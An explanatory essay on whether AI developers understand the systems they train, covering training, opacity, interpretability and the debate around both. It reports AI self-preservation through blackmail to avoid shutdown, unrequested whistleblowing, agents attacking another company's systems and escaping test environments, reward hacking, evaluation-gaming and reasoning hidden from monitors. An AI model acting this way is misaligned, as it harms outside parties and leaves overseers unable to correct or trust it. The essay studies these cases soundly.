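# What AI developers do and do not know about the systems they build

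## What is claimed, and how these systems are made

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in common use are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data. Engineers write a training program, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until they turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an acceptable output. No one writes the resulting system line by line. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are made this way, as are many of the systems that rank social media posts, choose advertisements, or estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan.

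The claim is that the people who build AI systems do not fully know what the systems can do or how they reach their objectives. More than 100 independent experts state a version of this claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", and that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) had already listed similar points and described them as reasonably widely shared among the researchers, mostly in private laboratories, who develop these models.

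A person can accept one part of this claim and reject another, so it helps to divide it into four questions:

1. What will a system be able to do, before anyone has trained it?
2. What can the finished system do now?
3. By what internal steps does it do it?
4. Towards what end does it do it?

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows why forecasting a system's abilities and measuring them are separate problems. According to Bowman, its developers appear to have found only after training that it could learn a new practical task from a handful of examples. People discovered that it could do better on hard problems by writing out its reasoning several months after it became widely available to the public. A capability is something a system can do when used in some way, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Forecasters rely on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's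 error from its size, data and computing power. They have most trouble with emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones without showing in the trend. Testers of finished models depend on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out a model's best performance.

### How training works

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, though "weights" often means all of them. Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, and researchers have no idea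 how to choose good values for them in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, so they start with random ones.

The training objective is the quantity that training then pushes up or down. For a language model it is usually the error in predicting the next word. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next, the error is

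*L* = −ln *p*

Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, having read the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 20 per cent. The error is 1.61. At 50 per cent it would be 0.69, and at certainty zero. The training program now works out, for every parameter *w*, whether a slight increase in *w* would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. Mathematicians write this slope as ∂*L*/∂*w*. Then it moves all the parameters together by one small step downhill:

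*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size, a small number that the developers choose. A single step changes almost nothing, but the model goes through the exercise trillions of times. Nobody has to know why the new values work better than the old ones, as long as the error falls. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) likewise says that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, which is why people in the field often say these systems are grown rather than built.

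This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model is trained only to predict the next word of text from the internet, but it picks up some grammar, facts, literary styles and arithmetic because they all help with prediction. The resulting model is a poor assistant because, as Bowman notes, it tends to continue an instruction instead of following it. For example, it may respond to "Write a poem about rain" with a second item on a list of homework tasks.

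Developers therefore train the model further. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning has also produced models that write a chain of thought, a text in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

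In pre-training, each prediction has a right answer, the word on the page. In reinforcement learning, the developers supply only a score, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what they want. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, which may be a better answer or one that merely looks better to the person rating it. Code may also pass the tests without solving the problem. This is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. The learned goal, which is what a trained system's behaviour actually aims at, may therefore differ from the training objective that produced it.

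Older products are made the same way from other records. A recommender, the program that picks the next video or post, is trained on logs of what users saw and what they did next, such as clicking, scrolling past or watching for forty seconds. Training adjusts the parameters until the predicted reactions resemble the recorded ones. The program then scores candidates for each user and shows those with the highest scores. A risk score is trained on past cases with recorded outcomes, so its predictions reflect whatever produced those outcomes. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* recounts a case from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where a team used patient records to predict which people with pneumonia would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, and one of the rules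 advised sending home patients who also had asthma. The records did show this pattern, because hospital policy put such patients in intensive care, where they did so well that asthma seemed to lower the risk. The method had met its objective, but following its advice could have killed people. The team's neural networks were right more often than the readable rules. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, were sure that the networks had learned the same pattern about asthma, but in a form that would have made it hard to find.

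### What developers know

Developers know a great deal about the systems they build, including the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has published a single file of 200 lines that trains and runs a small model of the GPT type. He writes in *microgpt* that "everything else is just efficiency". A fuller version, with a web page to chat in, takes about 8,000 lines. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that four hours on rented chips, costing about $100, is enough to train a model that can hold a conversation. Large laboratories write far more code than this, mostly to spread the work over many machines, but they can read what they wrote. They also know the architecture, which is how many layers there are and what connects to what. They know which data sources they collected, how they filtered them and in what proportions they mixed them. They can also print out the value of every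 parameter.

The 200-line program shows why this does not settle the four questions. It produces names when trained on a list of names, and bad recipes when trained on recipes. The code is the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference by reading it. The data recipe narrows the possibilities, but someone can know it without knowing what the data contains. One person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. The parameter values do not exist until training has produced them, so they cannot help anyone forecast its result.

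Once a model's numbers exist, they determine its behaviour. Anyone with the numbers and enough hardware can compute how likely the model is to give any particular reply to any particular prompt. But doing so means running the model, and learning everything it can do this way would require running it on every possible prompt. Testers can only try a sample, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten words.

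Researchers can record the activation, or output, of each component while the model processes a prompt. Quanta Magazine compares the result to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers are still not an explanation. Developers know the exact training objective because they wrote it. If the system has learned anything that can properly be called a goal, however, that goal is not written in the code or stored in any single parameter.

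### Two credit scores

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income *I* in thousands, the percentage *U* of their credit limit that they have used, and the number *M* of payments they have missed in the past two years:

*S* = 500 + 4*I* − 3*U* − 60*M*

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 480. An applicant who earns 40,000, has used half the limit and has missed one payment scores 500 + 160 − 150 − 60 = 450, so the lender refuses the loan. Each of the three weights has a meaning. For example, a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 60 points, and without it this applicant would have scored 510 and been approved. Anyone can work out by hand what the formula will decide, how it reaches that decision and what raises or lowers a score.

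Now replace the formula by a small neural network with the same three inputs and one layer of 100 neurons. Neuron *j* computes

*h*ⱼ = max(0, *a*ⱼ*I* + *b*ⱼ*U* + *c*ⱼ*M* + *d*ⱼ)

and the score is a constant plus the sum of all the terms *v*ⱼ*h*ⱼ. That makes 501 parameters, and training sets every one of them. Take *c*₁₇, the weight on missed payments in neuron 17, and suppose that its value is 0.7. What does the 0.7 mean? For applicants who leave neuron 17 at zero, it has no effect. For the rest, its effect on the score depends on *v*₁₇, which may be positive or negative, and the other 99 neurons respond to the same missed payment in their own ways. So long as no neuron switches on or off, one more missed payment changes the score by the sum of *c*ⱼ*v*ⱼ over the neurons that are on. Which neurons are on varies from applicant to applicant, and so the price of a missed payment varies too. For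 some people it could even be a bonus.

The value 0.7 has a role only in combination with the other numbers. Doubling *a*₁₇, *b*₁₇, *c*₁₇ and *d*₁₇ and halving *v*₁₇ changes *c*₁₇ from 0.7 to 1.4 but leaves every applicant's score exactly the same.

With only three inputs, this is just an inconvenience. An analyst could chart the score over a grid of incomes, balances and missed payments, and come to understand the network fairly well without ever finding a meaning for *c*₁₇. The problem is serious in a language model, which takes in thousands of words at a time, too many to chart, and has billions of parameters, too many to study one by one. Naming whole neurons does not work well either. In an ordinary network, the OpenAI researchers write, each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to perform many distinct functions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that explains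 a model's behaviour by examining its internal numbers, therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for a recognisable concept, and for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a step of computation.

### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to someone who needs to know how it produces its results but cannot find out. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out. A company or a state may keep the system secret. The person may lack the technical skill to follow an account of it. Or the scale and form of machine learning may make it hard to understand, because mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions does not match what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

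The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and evaluate most of the leading models, partly because developers protect trade secrets. This secrecy does not limit what the developers themselves know. Nautilus describes a case that illustrates the other two reasons. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, built a neural network for a large insurance company and could not explain it to the client, whose staff had no training in machine learning. Such training might not have helped, because even experts cannot explain that kind of model.

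Burrell distinguished these forms of opacity because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses, they need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching or expert advice can make up for missing skill. If a company published every parameter of its best model, the secrecy would be gone but the mismatch with human reasoning would remain. Only this mismatch directly affects what the developers themselves can know.

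In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) sets aside concealment and lack of skill and asks what skilled builders and users might still fail to see. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a system can have any one without the others. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or procedure, a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. It can be missing even when people wrote the program by hand. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard software packages uncovered coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data. Reading the code would not reveal, for example, that cosmic rays had flipped bits in a telescope's electronics, or that a score predicting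 reoffending from past arrests had carried over a racial skew in who gets arrested.

In a note, Creel refines the scheme for neural networks, which involve at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Developers understand the learning algorithm, which fits in Karpathy's 200 lines. They can also keep good records of a run, but they lack functional transparency about the learned algorithm. Creel observes that someone with the weights and the input could trace the response of every neuron in a modest image classifier and predict its classification, and still not know how much each neuron contributed or why another network might classify differently.

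Developers understand even the learning process only in outline. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns the function a network has learned, from learning opacity, which concerns how the network learned it. The paper traces learning opacity to properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature, including feedback and sensitivity to initial conditions. Two training runs that use the same code and data but start from different random values generally end with different parameters, and a developer who knows the whole training procedure cannot tell by inspection why either run produced the parameters it did.

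## The case that developers do not understand their systems

The case has two parts: an argument from the way training works, and the testimony of people who do the training. The argument runs as follows:

1. No programmer specifies how a trained model will behave.
2. Training keeps whatever parameter values lower the error or raise the score.
3. Nothing in the training objective rewards values that a person could follow.
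4. So people have to discover a model's mechanisms and abilities afterwards, by studying it.

### From training to opacity

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software. When a video game character speaks a line or a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it is because a programmer wrote that behaviour. Nobody programmed the steps a language model follows to summarise a financial document, and Amodei writes that developers have no idea, "at a specific or precise level", why it chooses one word over another. His co-founder Chris Olah, who began much of the research into the inner workings of neural networks, likes to say that people grow these systems more than they build them. In a footnote, Amodei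 compares developers to gardeners, who choose the species, water, light and trellis. These choices roughly determine where a plant will grow, but not its exact shape.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a similar account in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledges that developers use many techniques, but says these mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large body of data.

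Training adjusts each parameter based only on whether a slight change would lower the error. Many different internal arrangements might lower it equally well, and the update rule has no term for how easily a person could follow them. Amodei writes that models are "not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans".

Training often favors arrangements that mix concepts together, although a legible one could arise without anyone trying to produce it. A network that gives every concept its own neuron can represent only as many concepts as it has neurons. Language models get around this limit by storing concepts as combinations of neurons, which Anthropic's researchers named superposition. This is why most single neurons have so many functions.

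Suppose that a network has two neurons and needs to keep three concepts apart, say rain, debt and music. It can give each concept its own pair of values:

rain = (1, 0)  debt = (−½, ½√3)  music = (−½, −½√3)

These are three directions, 120 degrees apart. A later layer detects debt by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in debt's pair and adding the results. The sum is 1 if debt alone is present and −½ if rain or music alone is, so a layer that ignores negative numbers gets the right answer. However, the first neuron is nonzero for all three concepts, so a researcher who watches it alone will find that it stands for no particular concept. The scheme fails if all three concepts are present at once, because their values cancel, but the network loses little because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

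The argument shows that people have to look inside a trained model, but not how much they will find there. Bodies did not evolve to be easy to understand either, yet physiologists worked out what the heart does. Amodei himself reports that researchers found a neuron in an image model that detects cars partly by detecting wheels underneath. Bowman was less hopeful about language models in 2023. He expected any precise explanation of their behaviour to be too complex for a human to understand, because they have hundreds of billions of connections and use some of them many times on a single piece of text.

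### How much people say they do not know

The strong version of the claim is that people understand almost nothing about these systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI built by present methods is likely to end in catastrophe, take this view in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, where their answer is "No." They guess that interpretability is only between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to being able to deal with AI's main problems. The ends of that range differ by a factor of a hundred, so it is more an impression than a measurement. They also quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on finding features, as saying in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

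Amodei's most quoted line, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", sounds just as strong, but the rest of his essay is more moderate. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had identified at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts. Amodei would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, though Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. He worried that AI might advance too fast to allow that much time.

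On this moderate version of the case, developers understand their systems only partly and are falling behind, which can happen even as their understanding grows. Suppose researchers identify 30 million of a model's billion concepts, and a year later better methods let them identify 90 million of a successor's ten billion. They would know three times as many concepts, but the share they know would have dropped from 3 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

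Bowman's claim in 2023 was narrower and easier to test. He wrote that no technique could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output, and that techniques that at first seemed to give insight had often turned out to be severely misleading. He also said that a laboratory investing in a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable abilities but can say little about what they will be or how to prepare for them.

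Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made several admissions about different gaps in knowledge. He was speaking about the inner workings of models when he told a summit in Geneva in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote this remark in a *Behind the Curtain* column about how little developers understand their models, but it concerns AI's effects. Engineers can understand a machine without foreseeing all its effects, as they did with the car. Later that year, when an interviewer asked whether Anthropic's approach to development was safe, Altman said that he did not know, and that he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI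 was doing either. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* makes clear that he was talking about how little rival companies see of one another's practices.

In a more specific admission, Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI does not know what new capabilities its models will gain as their prediction error enters a particular range, and may not be testing for them. OpenAI tracks this error as log-perplexity, the average of −log *p* over text kept out of training, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects the new capabilities to appear as log-perplexity enters the range from 0.68 to 0.70. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the geometric average of *p* in that range is about one half.

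He also proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*). Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also called for such limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where it should lie or who would check. A company that proposes to wait for better monitoring concedes that its present methods will not be enough for the models it expects to build. This fits the moderate version better than the strong one because it concerns future models.

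### The Deep Blue comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as their example of a system its developers understood. They write that its engineers could have told you what every number inside the program meant, including every number it generated while running, and that it meant nothing else. The engineers could also have predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares quote no IBM engineer to support this, but it is roughly what one would expect of a program that people wrote by hand.

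A hand-written chess program might treat having a rook on a file with no pawns in its way as worth 0.25 pawns. An engineer who raises that number to 0.5 knows that the program will give up more to get its rooks onto such files. The number works like the 60 points that the simple credit formula deducts for a missed payment. A parameter in a language model is more like the weight of 0.7 in neuron 17 of the credit network, because nobody can say, without running the network, what changing that weight to 0.8 would do.

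Developers know the equations by which a model turns its input into an output, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is knowledge at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds needs an explanation of the gears. An explanation in terms of quantum fields would be useless, even though quantum physics governs every atom in those gears.

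They apply the same standard to a success they admire. In late 2024 people noticed that language models tended to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had already recorded which words and sentences most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. Its researchers asked the small model which number was bigger and looked for the most active positions, especially on the word "bigger". The summaries for some of them mentioned the attacks of 11 September, dates in general, or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

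Yudkowsky writes that he applauded as soon as the demonstration ended. He also notes that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. The researchers had learned what many of the numbers were related to, but not the whole meaning of any one of them. Those numbers were activations, which show what a model is responding to at a given moment. Explaining why it responds that way would require understanding the parameters, which is harder.

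The comparison sets a very high standard, perhaps higher than developers need. By this account, Deep Blue's engineers could explain its numbers, but they could not predict its moves without running it, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. The Transluce researchers found and removed the cause of an error without fully explaining a single number. Yudkowsky and Soares say that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though they concede that they did not calculate this figure. The comparison is more convincing about when developers learn what a system's parts do. Engineers who write a program by hand have to know what a part is for before they add it, whereas developers who train a model get all the parts at once and find out later what some of them do.

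### Why the gap may widen

Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in *Science* in June 2026 that people have a narrowing window in which to understand AI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*, they want people to keep understanding AI well enough to oversee it meaningfully, and think even partial understanding is useful if it catches risks early. They do not ask anyone to understand every parameter. They expect the gap in understanding to widen, for reasons that have more to do with how people build and use these systems than with the size of the models.

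Horvitz and West start with AI systems that design and refine other AI systems, in "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". Performance may keep improving while people see less and less of how. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. If it happens, developers will know less about the part of the subject they now know best. They can read the training code and the data recipe because they wrote them, but if an AI system chose the architecture or the data mixture, they would have to find out about that choice afterwards. Pachocki says that OpenAI's latest models have already had meaningful design input from AI, though he attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Horvitz and West suggest that a system that contributes to its own development should also produce explanations and supporting information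 that people can examine.

They also expect AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to communicate with one another more and more. The messages could drift so far from human language and patterns of reasoning that only the agents understand them. This is what they call interactional opacity. In July 2026, during a test, a large number of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators could still read the agents' reasoning afterwards, and VandeHei and Allen quote the clipped English of one agent that had recognised the attack as out of bounds: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But there was so much material that the investigators had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they themselves called often unreliable. So people may lose track of what agents are doing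 well before the language becomes unreadable.

Horvitz and West also worry about models that recognise an evaluation and give the responses that evaluators expect. Developers share this concern. Pachocki expects that models will become more aware of evaluation and that current auditing methods will degrade further. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing whether models stick to their intended goals, wrote in September 2026 that such auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, for example from interpretability.

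Developers have so far been able to read at least some of the reasoning of models that write out a chain of thought. In 2025 a group of 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, warned that they could soon lose the ability to understand such models, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Late in 2026 Brockman explained why, saying that monitoring the written reasoning may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

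Another reason is that an agent that stays with a user for a long time can build a detailed model of that person's preferences and fears, while the person learns nothing comparable about the agent. Horvitz and West raise what they call a more subtle possibility, that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". The leading laboratories show little sign of this. VandeHei and Allen report that every one of them now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. But these teams are small compared with the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much money.

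Horvitz and West are making a forecast, which better tools could prove wrong. But many people inside the laboratories seem to share their pessimism. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources for the view that the gap between AI's power and human control over it is widening dangerously fast.

### What the admissions are worth

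The people who trained a model have its parameters, its data and tools that outsiders lack, so if they cannot explain something it does, probably nobody can. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, describes how much everyone else depends on them. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. This dependence also limits what a company's admission of ignorance can prove, because outsiders cannot tell how much the company has worked out and kept to itself. A chief executive may also know less than the company's researchers, and "understand" can mean different things. Bowman's statement about what no technique could do is better evidence than a general admission of ignorance, because a single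 working technique would refute it.

Developers can also benefit from admitting that they do not understand their systems. In his essay, Amodei asks for export controls on chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. He also argues against requiring companies to inspect their models' inner workings at this stage, advertises jobs at Anthropic, and says the company will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations. The limits OpenAI proposes would also bind its rivals. Altman voiced his doubts about Anthropic the day before the company expected its shares to begin trading. Some critics go further and regard such admissions as marketing.

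Yet some of these statements plainly work against the speaker's interests. Amodei tells potential customers that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, and that it is a legal obstacle where the law requires an explanation, as with mortgage assessments. Few companies would invent such a defect in their own product. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was being trained, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". That is OpenAI's own assessment, but a pause is harder to explain as publicity than an essay.

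Some of the people who make this claim have no AI model to sell, though few are wholly disinterested. Bowman worked at both New York University and Anthropic when he wrote his paper. Horvitz works for Microsoft, but West does not. Yudkowsky and Soares sell no models, but they have written a book about the danger of AI and spent years warning of it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, told Axios that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they could with traditional software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it." These people disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, so a shared commercial motive cannot easily explain why they agree on this point. Researchers inside the laboratories have also publicly contradicted an investor's claim that the problem was "resolved", although reassurance might have suited their employers.

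Anyone with a laptop can test the argument from training without relying on these witnesses, by running Karpathy's 200-line program, printing the parameters of the small model it produces, and trying to say what one of them means.

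## The case that developers understand them well enough

Someone who fails that test may still understand the model well enough for some purposes. People who dispute the claim rarely say they could explain a single parameter. Some have said researchers can already see how models reason. Others think there is less to explain than developers suggest, or that good test results make an explanation unnecessary. Some also suspect that developers exaggerate the mystery because it suits them.

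### Has the problem been solved?

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Biden to object to his executive order on AI. The firm said that although supporters of safety rules often refer to the "black box" nature of AI models, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, signed the letter, as did the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also lists the heads of the AI start-ups Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify as signatories.

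Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). The firm also made the claim in its written evidence on large language models to a UK House of Lords committee. Much of that evidence reuses the American text, adapted to refer to Britain.

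The firm did not say which advances it meant. It was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, and Casado's statement compares open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people checking each line of code for flaws. This argument depends on the black box problem being solved, because volunteers cannot find flaws in a published model's parameters by reading them, as they can with code.

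Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, suspected that the claim grew out of publicity for interpretability research. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he complained that Anthropic oversold its results. Anthropic's main result from the autumn of 2023 was extracting understandable features from a small, one-layer language model. Readers replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much work remained, and that Andreessen Horowitz was to blame.

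Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" what he signed and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it was untrue. This account comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* by Yudkowsky and Soares, who are not neutral. They add that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor the signatories have corrected the record with either government.

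A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. In an earlier op-ed on health care, Andreessen Horowitz argued that people can capture and explain more of what goes on inside an AI system than inside a human mind. The part about capturing more is right, because researchers can change any number in a model and run the same input again, which no neuroscientist can do with a patient. Nanda called neural networks "only kind of a black box" in an interview with Robert Wiblin.

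But this access has not led to a full explanation. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't think researchers can realistically understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. In January 2025, more than a year after Casado's statement, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long paper on what their field had yet to solve.

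### Is there a mystery at all?

Arlie Coles, an AI researcher who works on speech and language, wrote in a 2023 article, "We do know what we're building and how it works" (quoted in Mind Matters, *Do AI Developers Really Not Know What They're Making?*, 2023). Coles thinks people understand AI much better than those who predict disaster suggest.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has the most developed argument of this kind. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?*, she explains that a chatbot only predicts words when someone asks it a question, and does not search a database for relevant documents. She says the result looks plausible because the training data is enormous and the algorithm is well built. In *"AI" Hurts Consumers and Workers* (2023), Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, conclude that "these systems do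 not understand anything".

Bender and Hanna argue in *Beyond the Hype* that chatbots seem to understand language because readers supply the understanding themselves. People make sense of language by relying on everything they know or guess about whoever produced it, and they do this with a chatbot's sentences too. Even a very simple program can trigger this habit. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, played a psychotherapist by following a short list of rules. If a user's message contained the word "everybody", for example, it could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" The reply sounds attentive, even though a simple rule fully explains how it was produced.

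In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) objects to developers who call their models' capabilities mysterious. She names Bowman and finds such talk "quite suspect". Developers infer a capability, such as reasoning, from a model's scores on a limited set of test questions. Bender says this inference has no support without a theory of how the system gets the expected answers more often than chance. Her alternative hypothesis is that the model reproduces patterns in the distribution of words and its testers mistake the result for reasoning, in which case they are looking for the source of an ability the model does not have.

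In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) applies a similar argument to a well-known experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave the model emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 84 per cent of the runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising, because the prompt contained a threat and a compromising secret and left the model to choose between blackmail and accepting the shutdown. In his view, the model continued the story in a way that suited the material. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values" and gave it records of an invented drug trial, and Claude wrote emails reporting fraud. Salvaggio argues that the model was not making a moral choice in either case, and writes that "we know how that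 part works."

Salvaggio may be right about both cases, but his account would have fitted other results equally well. Some stories have office workers threatening blackmail, and others have them accepting dismissal. If Claude had accepted the shutdown in 84 per cent of the runs, that could also be explained as following statistical patterns. Predicting whether the figure will be 84 per cent or 4 per cent requires knowing which patterns the model has learned and which of them a given prompt will bring out. Salvaggio concedes that this part is opaque, writing that nobody can yet say how a model infers particular correlations from its training data.

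A system can also be unpredictable without having a mind. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air and don't think storms have intentions, yet they cannot say where it will rain on a given afternoon next month. Bender's warning about imagining a mind behind the text is therefore compatible with most of what Bowman said about ignorance. They disagree about whether the abilities are real, but some of these abilities can be checked without settling what counts as reasoning. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, will accept a correct proof from a model whether or not anyone thinks the model understood it. If a model regularly proves new theorems, that ability needs an explanation. Bender is right that there is no theory of how it does so, and the developers admit something close to this.

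### Is testing enough?

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. The pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the body's production of substances called prostaglandins. Knowing how a drug works does not make it safe either. Chemists designed the painkiller Vioxx to act on a particular enzyme and so spare the stomach, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. If doctors need trials of a drug but not an explanation of how it works, the argument goes, AI should not be held to a stricter standard.

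Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, develop this line of thought, although they compare AI with surgeons rather than drugs. They accept that evidence about a model's inner workings is useful. The fallacy, in their view, is to make it the deciding condition for using the model. Their argument goes like this:

1. How a system works is one question, and whether a hospital or a bank should use it for a particular job is another.
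2. A model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, so permission should cover a particular use, never the model in general.
3. Societies already give this kind of permission to experts whose thinking nobody can inspect.
4. Where people can check a system's outputs independently, they do not need to know its mechanism.
5. Where they do know the mechanism, they still need ways to monitor the system, hold someone responsible for it, appeal against its decisions and withdraw it.
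6. Permission should therefore depend on these outside checks, with evidence about the mechanism as one input.

For the second step, they cite a field experiment with management consultants in which the effect of AI varied so much by task that no single judgment of the model could have covered the results. AI improved the speed and quality of the consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex problem, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who did not.

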